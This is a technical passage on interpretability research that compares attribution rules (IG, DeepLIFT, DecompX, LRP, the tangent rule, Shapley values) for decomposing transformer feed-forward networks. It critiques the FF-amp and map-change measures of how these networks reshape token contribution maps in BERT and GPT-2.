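*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, an attribution method that never assigns credit to biases. The paper supports this choice with the example of a ReLU neuron that has a bias of −10. When the input is below 10, the output is 0, and so is the input's credit under gradient × input. Just above 10, the output is still almost 0, but the input's credit jumps to a little over 10, and the bias gets about −10. IG with the bias as a contributor behaves the same way for ReLU. GELU smooths the jump, but the credit still changes much faster than the output. As the input rises from 9 to 11, the neuron's output rises by 1, while the token's credit rises from 1.4 to 9.3.

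Within a single neuron, both baselines multiply every token's part by a common factor, so the tokens' proportions at that neuron stay the same. The factors differ across neurons with different biases, which can change the map. Choosing the zero baseline because it simplifies the algebra is a matter of convenience. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that studies should report the reference point, the path and the other choices that define the credit.

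### DecompX and relevance propagation

The method most similar to this analysis is *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023), which follows each input token's contribution through all the layers of a model up to its prediction, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues start afresh at every layer. *DecompX* replaces the activation function $g$ with a straight line through the origin that meets its curve at the neuron's summed input $s$, then multiplies each contribution by the line's slope, $g(s)/s$.

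In the ICLR 2024 version, Kobayashi and colleagues call this a "coarse linear approximation" and present their own method as free of approximation. The closed form shows that the two rules have the same slope. Modarressi and colleagues also describe their line as an approximation. It would be a poor replacement for the function over its whole range, but they use it only at the point where it meets the curve, so the parts add up exactly. They assume that the activation function never decreases, which isn't quite true of GELU, but the formula only needs $g(0) = 0$.

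For one layer and the same incoming parts, the only remaining difference is the treatment of biases. DecompX has a variant that drops them, and its token parts are then identical to those of Kobayashi and colleagues. The full method divides each bias vector $b$ among the tokens, giving token $k$ the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{|b \cdot z_k|}{\sum_{m} |b \cdot z_m|}$$

where $z_k$ is the token's part before the bias is added. A bias thus goes mostly to long parts that lie along its direction. Suppose A's part is $(2, 0)$, B's is $(0, 2)$ and the bias is $(-1, 0)$. Kept separate, the bias leaves the shares at 50% each. DecompX gives all of it to A, whose part becomes $(1, 0)$, and A's share falls to 33%. With the biases shared out, the tokens' parts add up to the whole output, which is useful for explaining a prediction. For a study of context mixing it has the disadvantage that a token's part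 then contains something that didn't come from any token.

The proportional rule is older than either method. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, works backwards from one output of a network, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. In its most common form, ε-LRP, the total includes the bias, so the bias also receives a share. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that ε-LRP is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with the slope $g(s)/s$ in place of the gradient at every nonlinear function. They also noted that for ReLU and tanh this slope is the average gradient between 0 and $s$, which is the integral in the closed form.

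They found that ε-LRP gave meaningless results with activation functions that do not pass through the origin, such as the sigmoid. For these functions, $g(s)/s$ becomes extremely large when $s$ is close to 0, so a few inputs are assigned nearly all the credit. For GELU, this ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so the problem does not arise.

Although the rules coincide at a single neuron, they can part ways over a deep network. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that average slopes, unlike gradients, do not obey the chain rule. Multiplying them layer by layer, as relevance propagation does, can therefore give different credits for two networks that compute the same function. IG applied to a whole network avoids this. Inside one feed-forward network the problem does not come up, since there is only one nonlinear step. (The closed form as it stands does not cover gated designs such as ModernBERT's.)

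### The slope at the point or the slope along the way

Instead of the line from the origin, one can use the tangent, the line that touches the curve at $s$ and has the same slope there. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, did this for models that predict text from left to right. Each token's part is multiplied by $g'(s)$. The tangent usually misses the origin, and the height at which it crosses the vertical axis goes to the bias term. For GELU,

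$$g'(s) = \Phi(s) + s\,\varphi(s), \qquad \text{remainder} = -s^2 \varphi(s)$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the normal distribution. This decomposition is also exact, since the tangent has the right value at $s$.

With ReLU the two slopes are identical, at 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. This is also why ε-LRP reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks, an equivalence that Ancona and colleagues, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) all derive. With GELU the slopes differ:

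| Summed input $s$ | GELU output | IG factor $\Phi(s)$ | Tangent slope $g'(s)$ | Tangent remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| −1 | −0.16 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.08 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 1.09 | −0.22 |

When the sum is −1, the tangent and IG give opposite signs. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and is still decreasing at −1, so a small increase in the sum lowers the output, and the tangent reverses the sign of every token's contribution. IG keeps the sign and passes on 16% of each contribution. Beyond about 3 in either direction the two slopes are almost equal, so the choice of rule matters mainly for neurons whose sum is closer to zero.

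The tangent gives the effect of a small change in a token's part, while IG spreads the whole output over the parts that produced it. A contribution map is supposed to show where the output came from, which favours IG. Another drawback of the tangent is that its remainder goes into the bias term and is left out of the map, even though it depends on the tokens through the function's curvature at the summed input.

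### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for tokens that switch neurons on or off. A contributor's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the contributors one at a time.

For the ReLU neuron that receives 3 from A and −1 from B, the tokens can be added in two orders. If A comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 3, and B then lowers it to 2. If B comes first, it changes nothing, and A then raises the output from 0 to 2. Averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of 2.5 for A and −0.5 for B, while IG gives 3 and −1. With GELU, the Shapley values are 2.55 and −0.60, while IG gives 2.93 and −0.98. For ReLU without biases, the two methods differ only when tokens push a neuron in opposite directions. If all tokens push the same way, both methods assign each token exactly its input, or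 zero if the inputs are negative.

Completeness is not a reason to choose IG over Shapley values, because both methods' attributions add up to the output, as they would under a rule that gave every token an equal share. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that IG is the only single-path method that always gives equal credit to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. But they acknowledge that Shapley values, which average over many paths, also have the properties they require.

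The disagreement is over how to divide credit in cases such as taking the smaller of two numbers, which is a matter of judgement. A network can compute the minimum of 3 and 1 as $3 - \operatorname{ReLU}(3 - 1)$, which contains the same neuron as before. IG credits the result entirely to the 1, while Shapley values credit half of it to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to credit only one input, since both are relevant to which is smaller.

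To correct this, they gave DeepLIFT a second rule, RevealCancel, which groups a neuron's positive inputs separately from its negative ones. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that the positive group's credit is the average of its effects when added before and after the negative group. For 3 and −1 this also gives 2.5 and −0.5. RevealCancel needs only a few evaluations of the activation function per neuron, whereas exact Shapley values need one for every subset of contributors, or $2^n$ for $n$ contributors. Kobayashi and colleagues ruled out Shapley values for their main experiments because they require so many evaluations, although a small comparison in the ICLR 2024 version gave similar results for both methods.

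Using RevealCancel or Shapley values would give up the single linear map, because RevealCancel uses two factors per neuron, one for positive parts and one for negative, and Shapley values can use a different factor for every token.

One argument for IG is that its credits do not depend on where the tokenizer splits a word. Suppose the tokenizer splits A into two subwords that contribute 1.5 each. IG still gives the subwords 3 together and B −1. The Shapley values change to 2.67 for the subwords together and −0.67 for B, though the neuron receives the same total from the word. IG's consistency helps in a study where many of the pairs are pieces of one word.

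The worked example gives a rough idea of how much the choice of rule matters. If neuron 1 reads $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ instead, it receives 3 from A and −1 from B. The shares after the network are then 27% and 73% under IG, and 24% and 76% under Shapley values. Both results are far from the original 60% and 40%. Only one of the two neurons receives opposing inputs here, so the gap between the rules could be wider in a network where most neurons do.

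## Measuring how much the feed-forward network changes the map

Once the activation function has been split, the contribution map can be computed before the feed-forward network, from the lengths of $c_{i \leftarrow j}$, and after it, from the lengths of $c_{i \leftarrow j} M_i$. Kobayashi and colleagues compare the two maps as a whole to get one number per layer, then cell by cell to get a score for every pair of tokens.

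### Map change

For a text of $n$ tokens, each map has $N = n^2$ cells. The researchers flatten each map into a single list and compute Spearman's $\rho$ between the two rankings of the cells, as they did for the maps of the attention block. If $d_k$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $k$, and no cells tie,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_k d_k^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

The map change is $1 - \rho$, averaged over all texts. It is 0 if the order of the cells stays the same, 1 if the two orders are unrelated and 2 if the network reverses the order completely.

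The main experiment in the ICLR 2024 version uses BERT-base and GPT-2 on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT's inputs are masked as in its training, so about 15 tokens in a passage of average length are mask tokens. In GPT-2, layer normalization comes before the network, so the "before" map already includes it. The averages over layers are:

| Component of the feed-forward block | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
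| Feed-forward network | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Layer normalization | 0.27 | 0.38 |

If the cell sizes before and after followed a joint normal distribution, a map change of 0.21 would mean that two randomly chosen cells of the map swap order about one time in five. For GPT-2's 0.15, it would be about one time in six. So the feed-forward network reorders the map, but by this measure less than the layer normalization next to it does.

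In BERT-base, the feed-forward network changes the map most in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. The "Tokyo" example came from layer 12, which is not among them. The February 2023 preprint gives similarities between 0.40 and 0.98, which correspond to map changes between 0.60, where the network rearranges much of the map, and 0.02, where it barely changes it.

### What the map change misses

Spearman's $\rho$ gives every cell the same weight, however small its contribution. In a passage of 122 tokens, most of the 14,884 cells have to be small, and reordering them can produce a sizeable map change. Shuffling a fraction $p$ of the cells at either end of the ranking, and leaving the rest alone, gives a map change of $p^3$. Shuffling the smallest 59% would give about 0.21, the same as BERT's average, while shuffling the largest 10% would give 0.001. We therefore can't tell from the average of 0.21 whether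 the network reorders the tokens that matter most to an output or those that contribute little.

The measure also stays the same when tokens' shares of an output change but their ranking does not, even if two tokens go from 60% and 40% to 99% and 1%.

Flattening causes a different problem, because it ranks cells from different output tokens against each other. Suppose the first output token receives contributions of 4 and 3, and the second receives 2 and 1. If the network multiplies the second row by 5, that row becomes 10 and 5. Neither output token's mix has changed, yet the map change is 1.6. Rescaling each row to sum to 1 beforehand would remove this effect, but rescaling each column would not.

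Whether the rows are rescaled matters for the comparison with layer normalization, which divides each row by that token's standard deviation. Without rescaling, some of layer normalization's 0.27 and 0.38 would come from that division, which doesn't change the shares within a row. The feed-forward network's figures could include a similar effect, since the network can lengthen one token's vector more than another's. Computing $\rho$ within each row and averaging over the rows would isolate the change in context mixing.

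GPT-2 is a left-to-right model, so its tokens receive nothing from later tokens, and almost half of the cells are zero in both maps. Counting these ties would raise $\rho$ so much that even a complete reversal of all the other cells would give a map change of only about 0.29. The map change for layer normalization is 0.38, so the researchers must have left the empty cells out.

### The FF-amp score

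The map change doesn't show which pairs' contributions rose or fell. To measure that, Kobayashi and colleagues use the FF-amp score, which is a pair's normalized contribution after the feed-forward network minus its normalized contribution before it. The score is positive if the network strengthened the pair and negative if it weakened it.

The meaning of "strengthened" depends on the normalization. In the preprint, the researchers rescale the maps so that each column sums to 1. With output tokens as rows and input tokens as columns, this makes the score

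$$\text{FF-amp}(i,j) = \frac{\lVert c_{i \leftarrow j} M_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert c_{k \leftarrow j} M_k \rVert} - \frac{\lVert c_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert c_{k \leftarrow j} \rVert}$$

The sums run over outputs, so the score is the share of token $j$'s total contribution to the text that goes to position $i$. Normalizing over inputs would instead give the share of what position $i$ receives that comes from token $j$, which is usually the quantity of interest in context mixing.

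The formula assumes that "column" in the preprint refers to this layout, though some researchers draw such maps the other way round. The code would show which layout the preprint uses, but Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues say only that they will release the code for this study soon, in *Implementations for 3 papers introducing to analyze Transformers using vector norms*.

The two normalizations can disagree even about the sign. Take a text of two tokens, A and B:

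| Contribution | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A to output A | 6 | 18 |
| B to output A | 2 | 4 |
| A to output B | 2 | 2 |
| B to output B | 6 | 6 |

B supplies 25% of what output A receives before the network and 18% after it, so normalizing over inputs gives this pair a score of −0.07. Output A receives 25% of what B contributes to the whole text before the network and 40% after it, so normalizing over outputs gives +0.15. The network lengthened every contribution to output A, but it lengthened A's own contribution more. If the scores are in fact normalized over outputs, a high score may mean only that the network produced a long vector at that position.

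Whether the map is normalized by row or by column, the scores in each normalized row or column sum to zero, because the shares sum to 1 both before and after the feed-forward network. By this measure, the network cannot strengthen one pair without weakening another, and the average score over a whole map is zero for any network. Which pairs are strengthened and which are weakened can be informative, but the existence of weakened pairs is not a separate finding.

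A negative score doesn't mean that a contribution shrank, either. Normalized over inputs, B's contribution to output A scored −0.07 although its length doubled.

The score is also a difference between shares, not a ratio. A pair that goes from 20% to 40% scores 0.20, while a pair that goes from 0.2% to 0.4% scores 0.002, though both have doubled. In a passage of 122 tokens the average share is 0.8%, so a pair with that share can fall by at most 0.008 but can rise by much more. Ranking pairs by FF-amp score therefore favours those that already had a large share or gained one, and many small losses can balance a few large gains. Scores can be larger in short texts, where the total is divided among fewer tokens.

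### Three meanings of "amplify"

Papers on transformers use "amplify" and "suppress" for at least three different quantities. The FF-amp score measures the share of a single pair.

Another quantity is the total share of a token's new vector that comes from other tokens. It was 18.8% for BERT-base in the 2021 study of the attention block. Scores for individual pairs don't determine this total. Suppose a token's new vector is 80% its own, 15% from B and 5% from C. If the network swaps the shares of B and C, one pair's score rises by 0.10 and the other's falls by 0.10, but context still supplies 20%. Vectors that point in opposite directions also cancel in the total but not in the map, so their pairs' scores may rise while the total does not.

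The word can also refer to the differences between the tokens' vectors. Attention averages over tokens, which tends to make their vectors more alike, and a component can counteract or reinforce this. A contribution map doesn't show which happens, because it records only lengths. If two tokens had similar vectors and the network reversed one of them, the vectors would become nearly opposite, but every cell of the map could stay the same.

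Kobayashi and colleagues measured the first of these quantities. A well-known result about feed-forward networks counteracting attention concerns the last quantity, so it neither supports nor contradicts their result.

### Do feed-forward networks keep token vectors apart?

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks made only of attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward networks. They proved that, under a condition on the weights and the input, all the token vectors converge to the same vector. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1.

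To measure it, they subtract from every token's vector the single vector that fits all of them best. Call the size of what remains $r$, which is 0 when all tokens have the same vector. After $L$ layers with $H$ heads of width $d_h$,

$$r_L \le \left(\frac{4 \kappa H \lambda}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)^{\frac{3^L - 1}{2}} r_0^{\,3^L}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a limit on the size of the attention weight matrices, and $\lambda$ is the feed-forward network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can multiply the distance between two inputs. Without a feed-forward network, $\lambda$ is 1.

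The exponent $3^L$ makes the collapse fast. If the bracket equals 1 and $r$ starts at 0.5, the upper limit is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than one hundred-millionth after three. This happens because attention computes its weights from the differences between tokens. As the tokens become more alike, every position weights the text in nearly the same way, which makes the next set of vectors even more alike.

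A feed-forward network with a larger $\lambda$ can slow this down. With $\lambda = 4$ in the same example, the limit stays at 0.5 however many layers there are. Dong and colleagues describe a "tug-of-war" between the two components. The formula gives only an upper limit on $r$, though, so raising that limit allows the vectors to stay apart but doesn't show that they do.

Dong and colleagues ran BERT and two related models, Albert and XLNet, on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the residual connections, the token vectors collapsed rapidly in all three models, and leaving the feed-forward networks in place did not seem to help. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because removing the residual connections gives the feed-forward networks inputs very different from those in training. They expected the collapse to be slower if the models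 were retrained.

The clearer evidence comes from a toy model, a single layer trained to move two points along two arcs of a circle and then applied repeatedly to its own output. With attention alone, the two points drifted together. Adding either a feed-forward network or a residual connection stopped this or slowed it drastically. The residual connection also tended to hold the points in place, but the feed-forward network did not. This shows that a feed-forward network can keep two vectors apart when trained without a residual connection, but BERT is trained with residual connections.

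Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalization plays no role in the collapse. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) refuted this by constructing networks of attention and layer normalization in which the vectors need not collapse, given suitable value matrices. With other value matrices, the vectors still collapse exponentially fast.

The feed-forward network's role is less settled. In *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, Cirrincione (2026) argues that models such as BERT don't need it to prevent collapse, because adding attention's output to the original vectors raises the rank for almost every input that doesn't already have full rank. On this view, the feed-forward network's unique contribution is to produce directions outside the span of the original token vectors.

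The argument about rank is weaker than it sounds, because rank doesn't measure distance. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.001)$ form a matrix of full rank even though they are almost identical. Proving that the rank goes up therefore doesn't rule out that the tokens become nearly indistinguishable, which is what Dong and colleagues' $r$ measures.

Papers also disagree over whether residual connections (also called skip connections) are enough to prevent rank collapse. *Transforming Rank* (2026) lists a 2025 preprint by Alman and Song titled *Only large weights (and not skip connections) can prevent the perils of rank collapse*. Cirrincione cites the preprint as consistent with the residual argument, but describes its claim as large weights *together with* skip connections, which is nearly the reverse of the title. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) treats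 both factors as adjustable and derives how strong the residual connections and how large the initial weights should be to avoid collapse at the start of training.

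## Which word pairs the feed-forward network strengthens

Kobayashi and colleagues used two methods to find which word pairs the feed-forward network strengthens. In the February 2023 preprint, they chose two kinds of pair in advance and tested whether these gained more than comparable pairs. In the revised version that went to ICLR, *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023), they took the pairs with the highest scores and labelled them by hand.

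### Pieces of one word and parts of one name

In the preprint, Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on text without masking. They first compared the FF-amp scores of token pairs from the same word, such as "fort" and "##night", with those of other pairs. They then did the same for token pairs from the same named entity, such as a first name and a surname. The named entities came from 1,000 sequences of CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text in which annotators have marked people, places and organizations.

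Both tests compared pairs that were equally far apart, because the pieces of a word are next to each other and most pairs of tokens in a text are not. A passage of 122 tokens has 14,762 ordered pairs of different tokens, and only 242 of them, or 1.6%, are neighbours. If the network strengthened all neighbouring pairs equally, a comparison with pairs from anywhere in the passage would make this look like an effect specific to pieces of the same word.

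Pieces of one word gained more than the matched pairs in layers 3 to 7 and 9 to 11, and parts of one name did so in layers 3 to 11. The researchers checked both differences with a bootstrap test, which redraws the data at random many times, allowing repeats, to see how much a difference depends on which examples were sampled. At their threshold of 0.05, chance alone would make fewer than one of the 12 layers pass each test on average, but eight passed for word pieces and nine for name parts. Results from different layers are not independent because they come from the same texts, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

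A statistically significant difference can be small, especially with so many pairs to compare. Scores from the news texts also can't be compared in size with scores from the Wikipedia passages, because shares are larger in short texts. The 1,000 sequences that Kobayashi and colleagues took from the same news collection for their 2021 study averaged 21 tokens, which makes the average share 4.8%.

The two tests also overlap, because many surnames are rare enough that the tokenizer splits them. Two pieces of one surname belong to both the same word and the same name, so part of the evidence for names may be the subword evidence counted twice.

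### The pairs with the highest scores

The preprint also lists the ten highest-scoring pairs in each layer. These examples show the range:

| Depth | Contributing token | Receiving token | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | opera | soap | compound noun |
| Early | ##night | week | two spans of time |
| Middle | with | charged | set phrase |
| Middle | fleming | colin | first name and surname |
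| Late | highway | highway | repeated word |

Only "Colin Fleming" belongs to one of the two kinds the researchers tested. "Soap opera" and "charged with" are expressions made of two whole words, and "##night" comes from a different word than "week". The network's effect therefore seems to extend beyond subwords and names, but the matched tests don't measure how far.

In three of the five examples, a word contributes to the one that usually comes before it: "opera" to "soap", "with" to "charged" and "Fleming" to "Colin". The second word narrows the meaning of the first. "Soap" has a different meaning before "opera", and "charged" before "with" usually concerns a crime rather than a battery. GPT-2 processes text only from left to right, so it could strengthen the contribution from "soap" to "opera" but not the reverse.

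In these examples, the strengthened pairs seem to shift from common expressions in the early layers to names and then to repeated words in the late layers. Five pairs are too few to establish this pattern, and the top-ten lists for all 12 layers contain only 120 pairs.

In the ICLR version's "Tokyo" example, the feed-forward network in layer 12 strengthened the word's contribution to the masked name of a country. Neither matched test would have counted this pair, because a city and its country are separate names and the preprint's input contained no mask tokens. Neither test found a greater gain in layer 12, either. But masked positions do depend more on context than others. In the 2021 study, Kobayashi and colleagues found that they took 19% to 30% of their new vectors from context in the middle and deep layers, compared with 15% to 20% for tokens overall. Those figures cover only the attention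 block, and the "Tokyo" example shows that the feed-forward network can add to this reliance on a relevant word.

### The hand-labelled pairs

For the ICLR version, one author labelled the 50 highest-scoring pairs in each layer, or 600 pairs for a 12-layer model such as BERT-base. The researchers compared these labels with those of randomly chosen pairs and pairs of neighbouring tokens. They concluded that feed-forward networks in both masked and left-to-right models emphasize "specific types of linguistic compositions", meaning combinations of tokens that form a larger unit.

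This design can pick up kinds of pair that nobody thought to test, such as set phrases, but its labels are more subjective than those in the matched tests. In those tests, the tokenizer determines which subwords belong to one word, and the CoNLL-2003 annotators had already marked the names. Deciding whether two words form a common expression takes more judgement. The only labeller was an author, who knew which result would support the study, and there was no second set of labels to compare.

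The comparison with random pairs is also easy to pass, because compounds, set phrases and word pieces nearly always consist of neighbouring tokens, while less than 2% of random pairs do. The comparison with neighbouring tokens is therefore the more informative test.

The labels describe the extreme cases, while the matched tests describe the typical case for two kinds of pair. Suppose a text has 10,000 pairs, of which 100 join pieces of one word, and 25 of these subword pairs are among the 50 highest-scoring pairs. Subword pairs then make up half of the top 50 but only 1% of all pairs. Yet the other 75 could all have weakened, and the average change for subword pairs could be negative. Conversely, every subword pair could strengthen slightly without any of them reaching the top 50.

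### Pairs that were already strong

FF-amp scores favour pairs that already had a large share before the feed-forward network, and neither design controls for this. Word pieces could therefore look special even if the network treated them the same as other context tokens.

Suppose the contributions to one token have lengths of 80 from the token itself, 15 from the other piece of its word and 5 from the neighbour on its other side. The network halves the token's own contribution and leaves the other two alone:

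| Source | Length before | Length after | Share before | Share after | FF-amp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token itself | 80 | 40 | 80% | 67% | −0.13 |
| Other piece of the word | 15 | 15 | 15% | 25% | +0.10 |
| Other neighbour | 5 | 5 | 5% | 8% | +0.03 |

The piece of the same word scores three times as high as the equally close neighbour, but its share was already three times as large before the feed-forward network and still is afterwards. The network changed only the balance between the token and its context. The same arithmetic applies if the shares are calculated over outputs, as they probably are in the preprint.

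Attention probably already draws more on the other piece of a word than on an equally close neighbour, and matching pairs for distance does not control for this. Comparing pairs that had similar shares before the network would, as would comparing the ratio of each contribution's length after the network to its length before. The natural comparison for the labelled pairs is the 50 pairs that had the largest contributions before the network. If that list contained just as many compounds and names, the high scores might come from attention rather than the network.

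The matched tests still give the firmer of the two results. In most layers of BERT-base, the network raises the shares of pairs within a word or a name more than those of other pairs at the same distance. It is less certain that the network strengthens these pairs specifically. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* finds that feed-forward networks combine subwords, which makes this more plausible, but that finding comes from a different kind of experiment on other language models. The evidence for set phrases and compounds consists of one person's labels and the examples.

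### Frequent words in the attention block

Another possible explanation is word frequency. Subword pairs come from fairly rare words, and many names are rare too. The pairs that served as a comparison were matched for distance alone and would have included "the", "of" and commas. The network might therefore strengthen contributions involving rare words, whether or not the two tokens form a unit. (The pieces themselves can be common. "##ing", for example, continues many different words.)

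There is good evidence that word frequency matters inside attention. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) counted how often each word occurs in a reproduction of BERT's training data and ranked the words from most to least frequent. They averaged, over all of BERT-base's attention heads, the attention weight a token receives and the length of the transformed vector that this weight multiplies. Frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the vector's length but only 0.06 with the weight. Frequent words therefore contribute less mainly because their vectors are shorter.

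Special tokens and punctuation account for some of this contrast. The period and the comma are the second and third most frequent entries in the vocabulary, and the separator token, which has large weights and short vectors, ranks 28th. Without special tokens, periods and commas, the correlation was 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight. The rarer remaining words therefore tend to have larger weights as well as longer vectors, but the tendency is weaker for weights.

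The 2020 result concerns what a token contributes to others, whereas in 2021 Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much of a token's new vector comes from its context. Over the whole attention block of BERT-base, this share had a correlation of −0.54 with frequency rank, so common words such as "the" tend to take proportionally more from their context than rare nouns do. They compare this with older methods of building sentence vectors, which reduce the weight of frequent words because those words carry little information about content.

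This was the only finding of the 2021 study that did not hold across model sizes:

| Model | Layers | Attention and residual connection | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | −0.83 | −0.71 |
| BERT-base | 12 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| BERT-small | 4 | −0.22 | 0.19 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

In the three smallest models, the final correlation is positive, so common words take a smaller share from context than rare words do. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that a model learns to discount frequent words only if it has enough capacity. Across 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, the correlation averaged −0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the standard model's −0.54 is towards the strong end. On three other datasets, the standard model's correlation was between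 −0.40 and −0.42. The researchers didn't test RoBERTa because its training data is hard to reproduce.

The table also shows why these results don't carry over to the feed-forward network. Including layer normalization changed the correlation by 0.30 or more in three of the six models, so one could not have predicted the new correlation from the old one. The feed-forward network could likewise strengthen, weaken or reverse the correlation.

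### Words that often occur together

In the ICLR version, Kobayashi and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the network strengthens pairs of words that tend to occur together. They compared the scores with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

$$\operatorname{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

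Here $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the probabilities of the two words and $p(a,b)$ is the probability of finding them together. The correlations with the scores were between 0.06 and 0.14. Squaring these shows that association between words explains only 0.4% to 2% of the variation in the scores across all pairs.

PMI may still explain which pairs score highest, because a correlation over all pairs depends mostly on the many unremarkable ones. Suppose that, out of 10,000 pairs, the 50 with the highest scores were also the 50 with the highest PMI, and that scores and PMI were unrelated everywhere else. The rank correlation would be only about 0.015. "Soap opera" and "charged with" are the kind of expression that has a high PMI, and most of the labelled pairs could be like them even though the overall correlation is low.

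PMI also can't show whether word frequency matters, because it divides by the frequencies of the two words. If two words each make up one token in 100, they would occur together by chance with a probability of one in 10,000. If they actually do so with a probability of one in 1,000, the ratio is 10. The ratio is also 10 for two words that each make up one token in 100,000 and occur together with a probability of one in a billion. The two pairs have the same PMI, although the words in the first are a thousand times as frequent. If the network favoured rare words regardless of their association, PMI might not show it.

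### Frequency in the outlier dimensions

Another reason to suspect frequency is that BERT's vectors carry information about it in their outlier dimensions, the few coordinates with very large values. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied two of these dimensions in BERT-base, 308 and 381. They ran the model on Wikipedia text and compared the size of each token's value in these dimensions with the token's frequency in a corpus similar to BERT's training data.

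The correlation was much higher for both coordinates than for randomly chosen ones. It was strongest in the middle layers for coordinate 381 and in the first layers for coordinate 308. Leaving out the special tokens did not change the overall trend. RoBERTa-base also has two coordinates that behave similarly.

These coordinates also affect the model's predictions. Puccetti and colleagues disabled them in BERT-base and had the model fill in masked tokens in 200,000 sentences. It predicted frequent tokens more often than before and rare tokens less often.

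To find out whether frequency causes the outliers, they trained three smaller models, each the size of BERT-medium, on differently prepared text. They tested them on MNLI, a benchmark in which a model judges how the meanings of two sentences are related, and then disabled the most important outlier dimension in each:

| Training text | Accuracy | Accuracy without the outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
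| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, many frequent tokens replaced by random rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Changing the token frequencies nearly removed the effect, which supports a causal role. But Puccetti and colleagues note that the altered text also produced a worse model, which could explain part of the smaller drop. The text in the second row had about a tenth as many separators, which are very frequent tokens, yet disabling the outlier dimension did far more damage. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on its outlier dimension because it had only one harmful one, while the first model had two.

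Given these results, the feed-forward network could change contributions according to token frequency if a token's contribution vector has large values in these coordinates and the network stretches or shrinks them. Puccetti and colleagues did not measure this. They compared the complete vector at each position, which mixes the contributions of many tokens, with the frequency of the token at that position. In a contribution map, that is the receiving token, but the suspicion about rare words concerns the contributing token at least as much.

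The pattern across layers doesn't clearly support the idea either. The correlation for coordinate 381 peaks in layers 4 to 6, where subword pairs also gained more than other pairs. But subword pairs gained in layers 10 and 11 too, where the correlations for both coordinates weaken.

No one seems to have directly tested whether a word's frequency drives the feed-forward effect. Such a test would take token pairs that are the same distance apart and have a similar share before the network, then compare their FF-amp scores with the frequency of the contributing token and, separately, of the receiving token. It would also repeat the subword comparison with frequency matched. If pieces of one word still gained more than equally rare tokens from different words, frequency could not be the whole explanation. If the difference disappeared, the preprint's results for words and names would be better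 described as results about rare tokens.

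## What the residual connection and layer normalization leave of the effect

An FF-amp score compares a pair's contribution just before the feed-forward network with its contribution just after it. Before the network's output reaches BERT's next layer, a residual connection adds the network's input back to it, and layer normalization rescales the sum. In the ICLR version of *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi and colleagues found that both steps tend to undo the network's changes to the contribution map.

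### Adding the input back

The vector that bypasses the network, $x'_i$, is the sum of the contribution vectors $c_{i \leftarrow j}$ and a bias. After the residual connection, token $j$'s contribution is therefore

$$z_{i \leftarrow j} = c_{i \leftarrow j} M_i + c_{i \leftarrow j}$$

where $M_i$ is the matrix that stands for the network at position $i$. The first term is the contribution as the network changed it, and the second is the same contribution as it was before. The second term pulls the map back towards its earlier state.

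In the worked example with two neurons, token A contributed $(3, -3, 0, 0)$ and token B contributed $(0, 0, 2, -2)$. The network turned these into $(1.5, -1.5, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 4, -4)$, which raised B's share from 40% to 73%. The residual connection adds the earlier vectors back, giving $(4.5, -4.5, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 6, -6)$, which lowers B's share to 57%.

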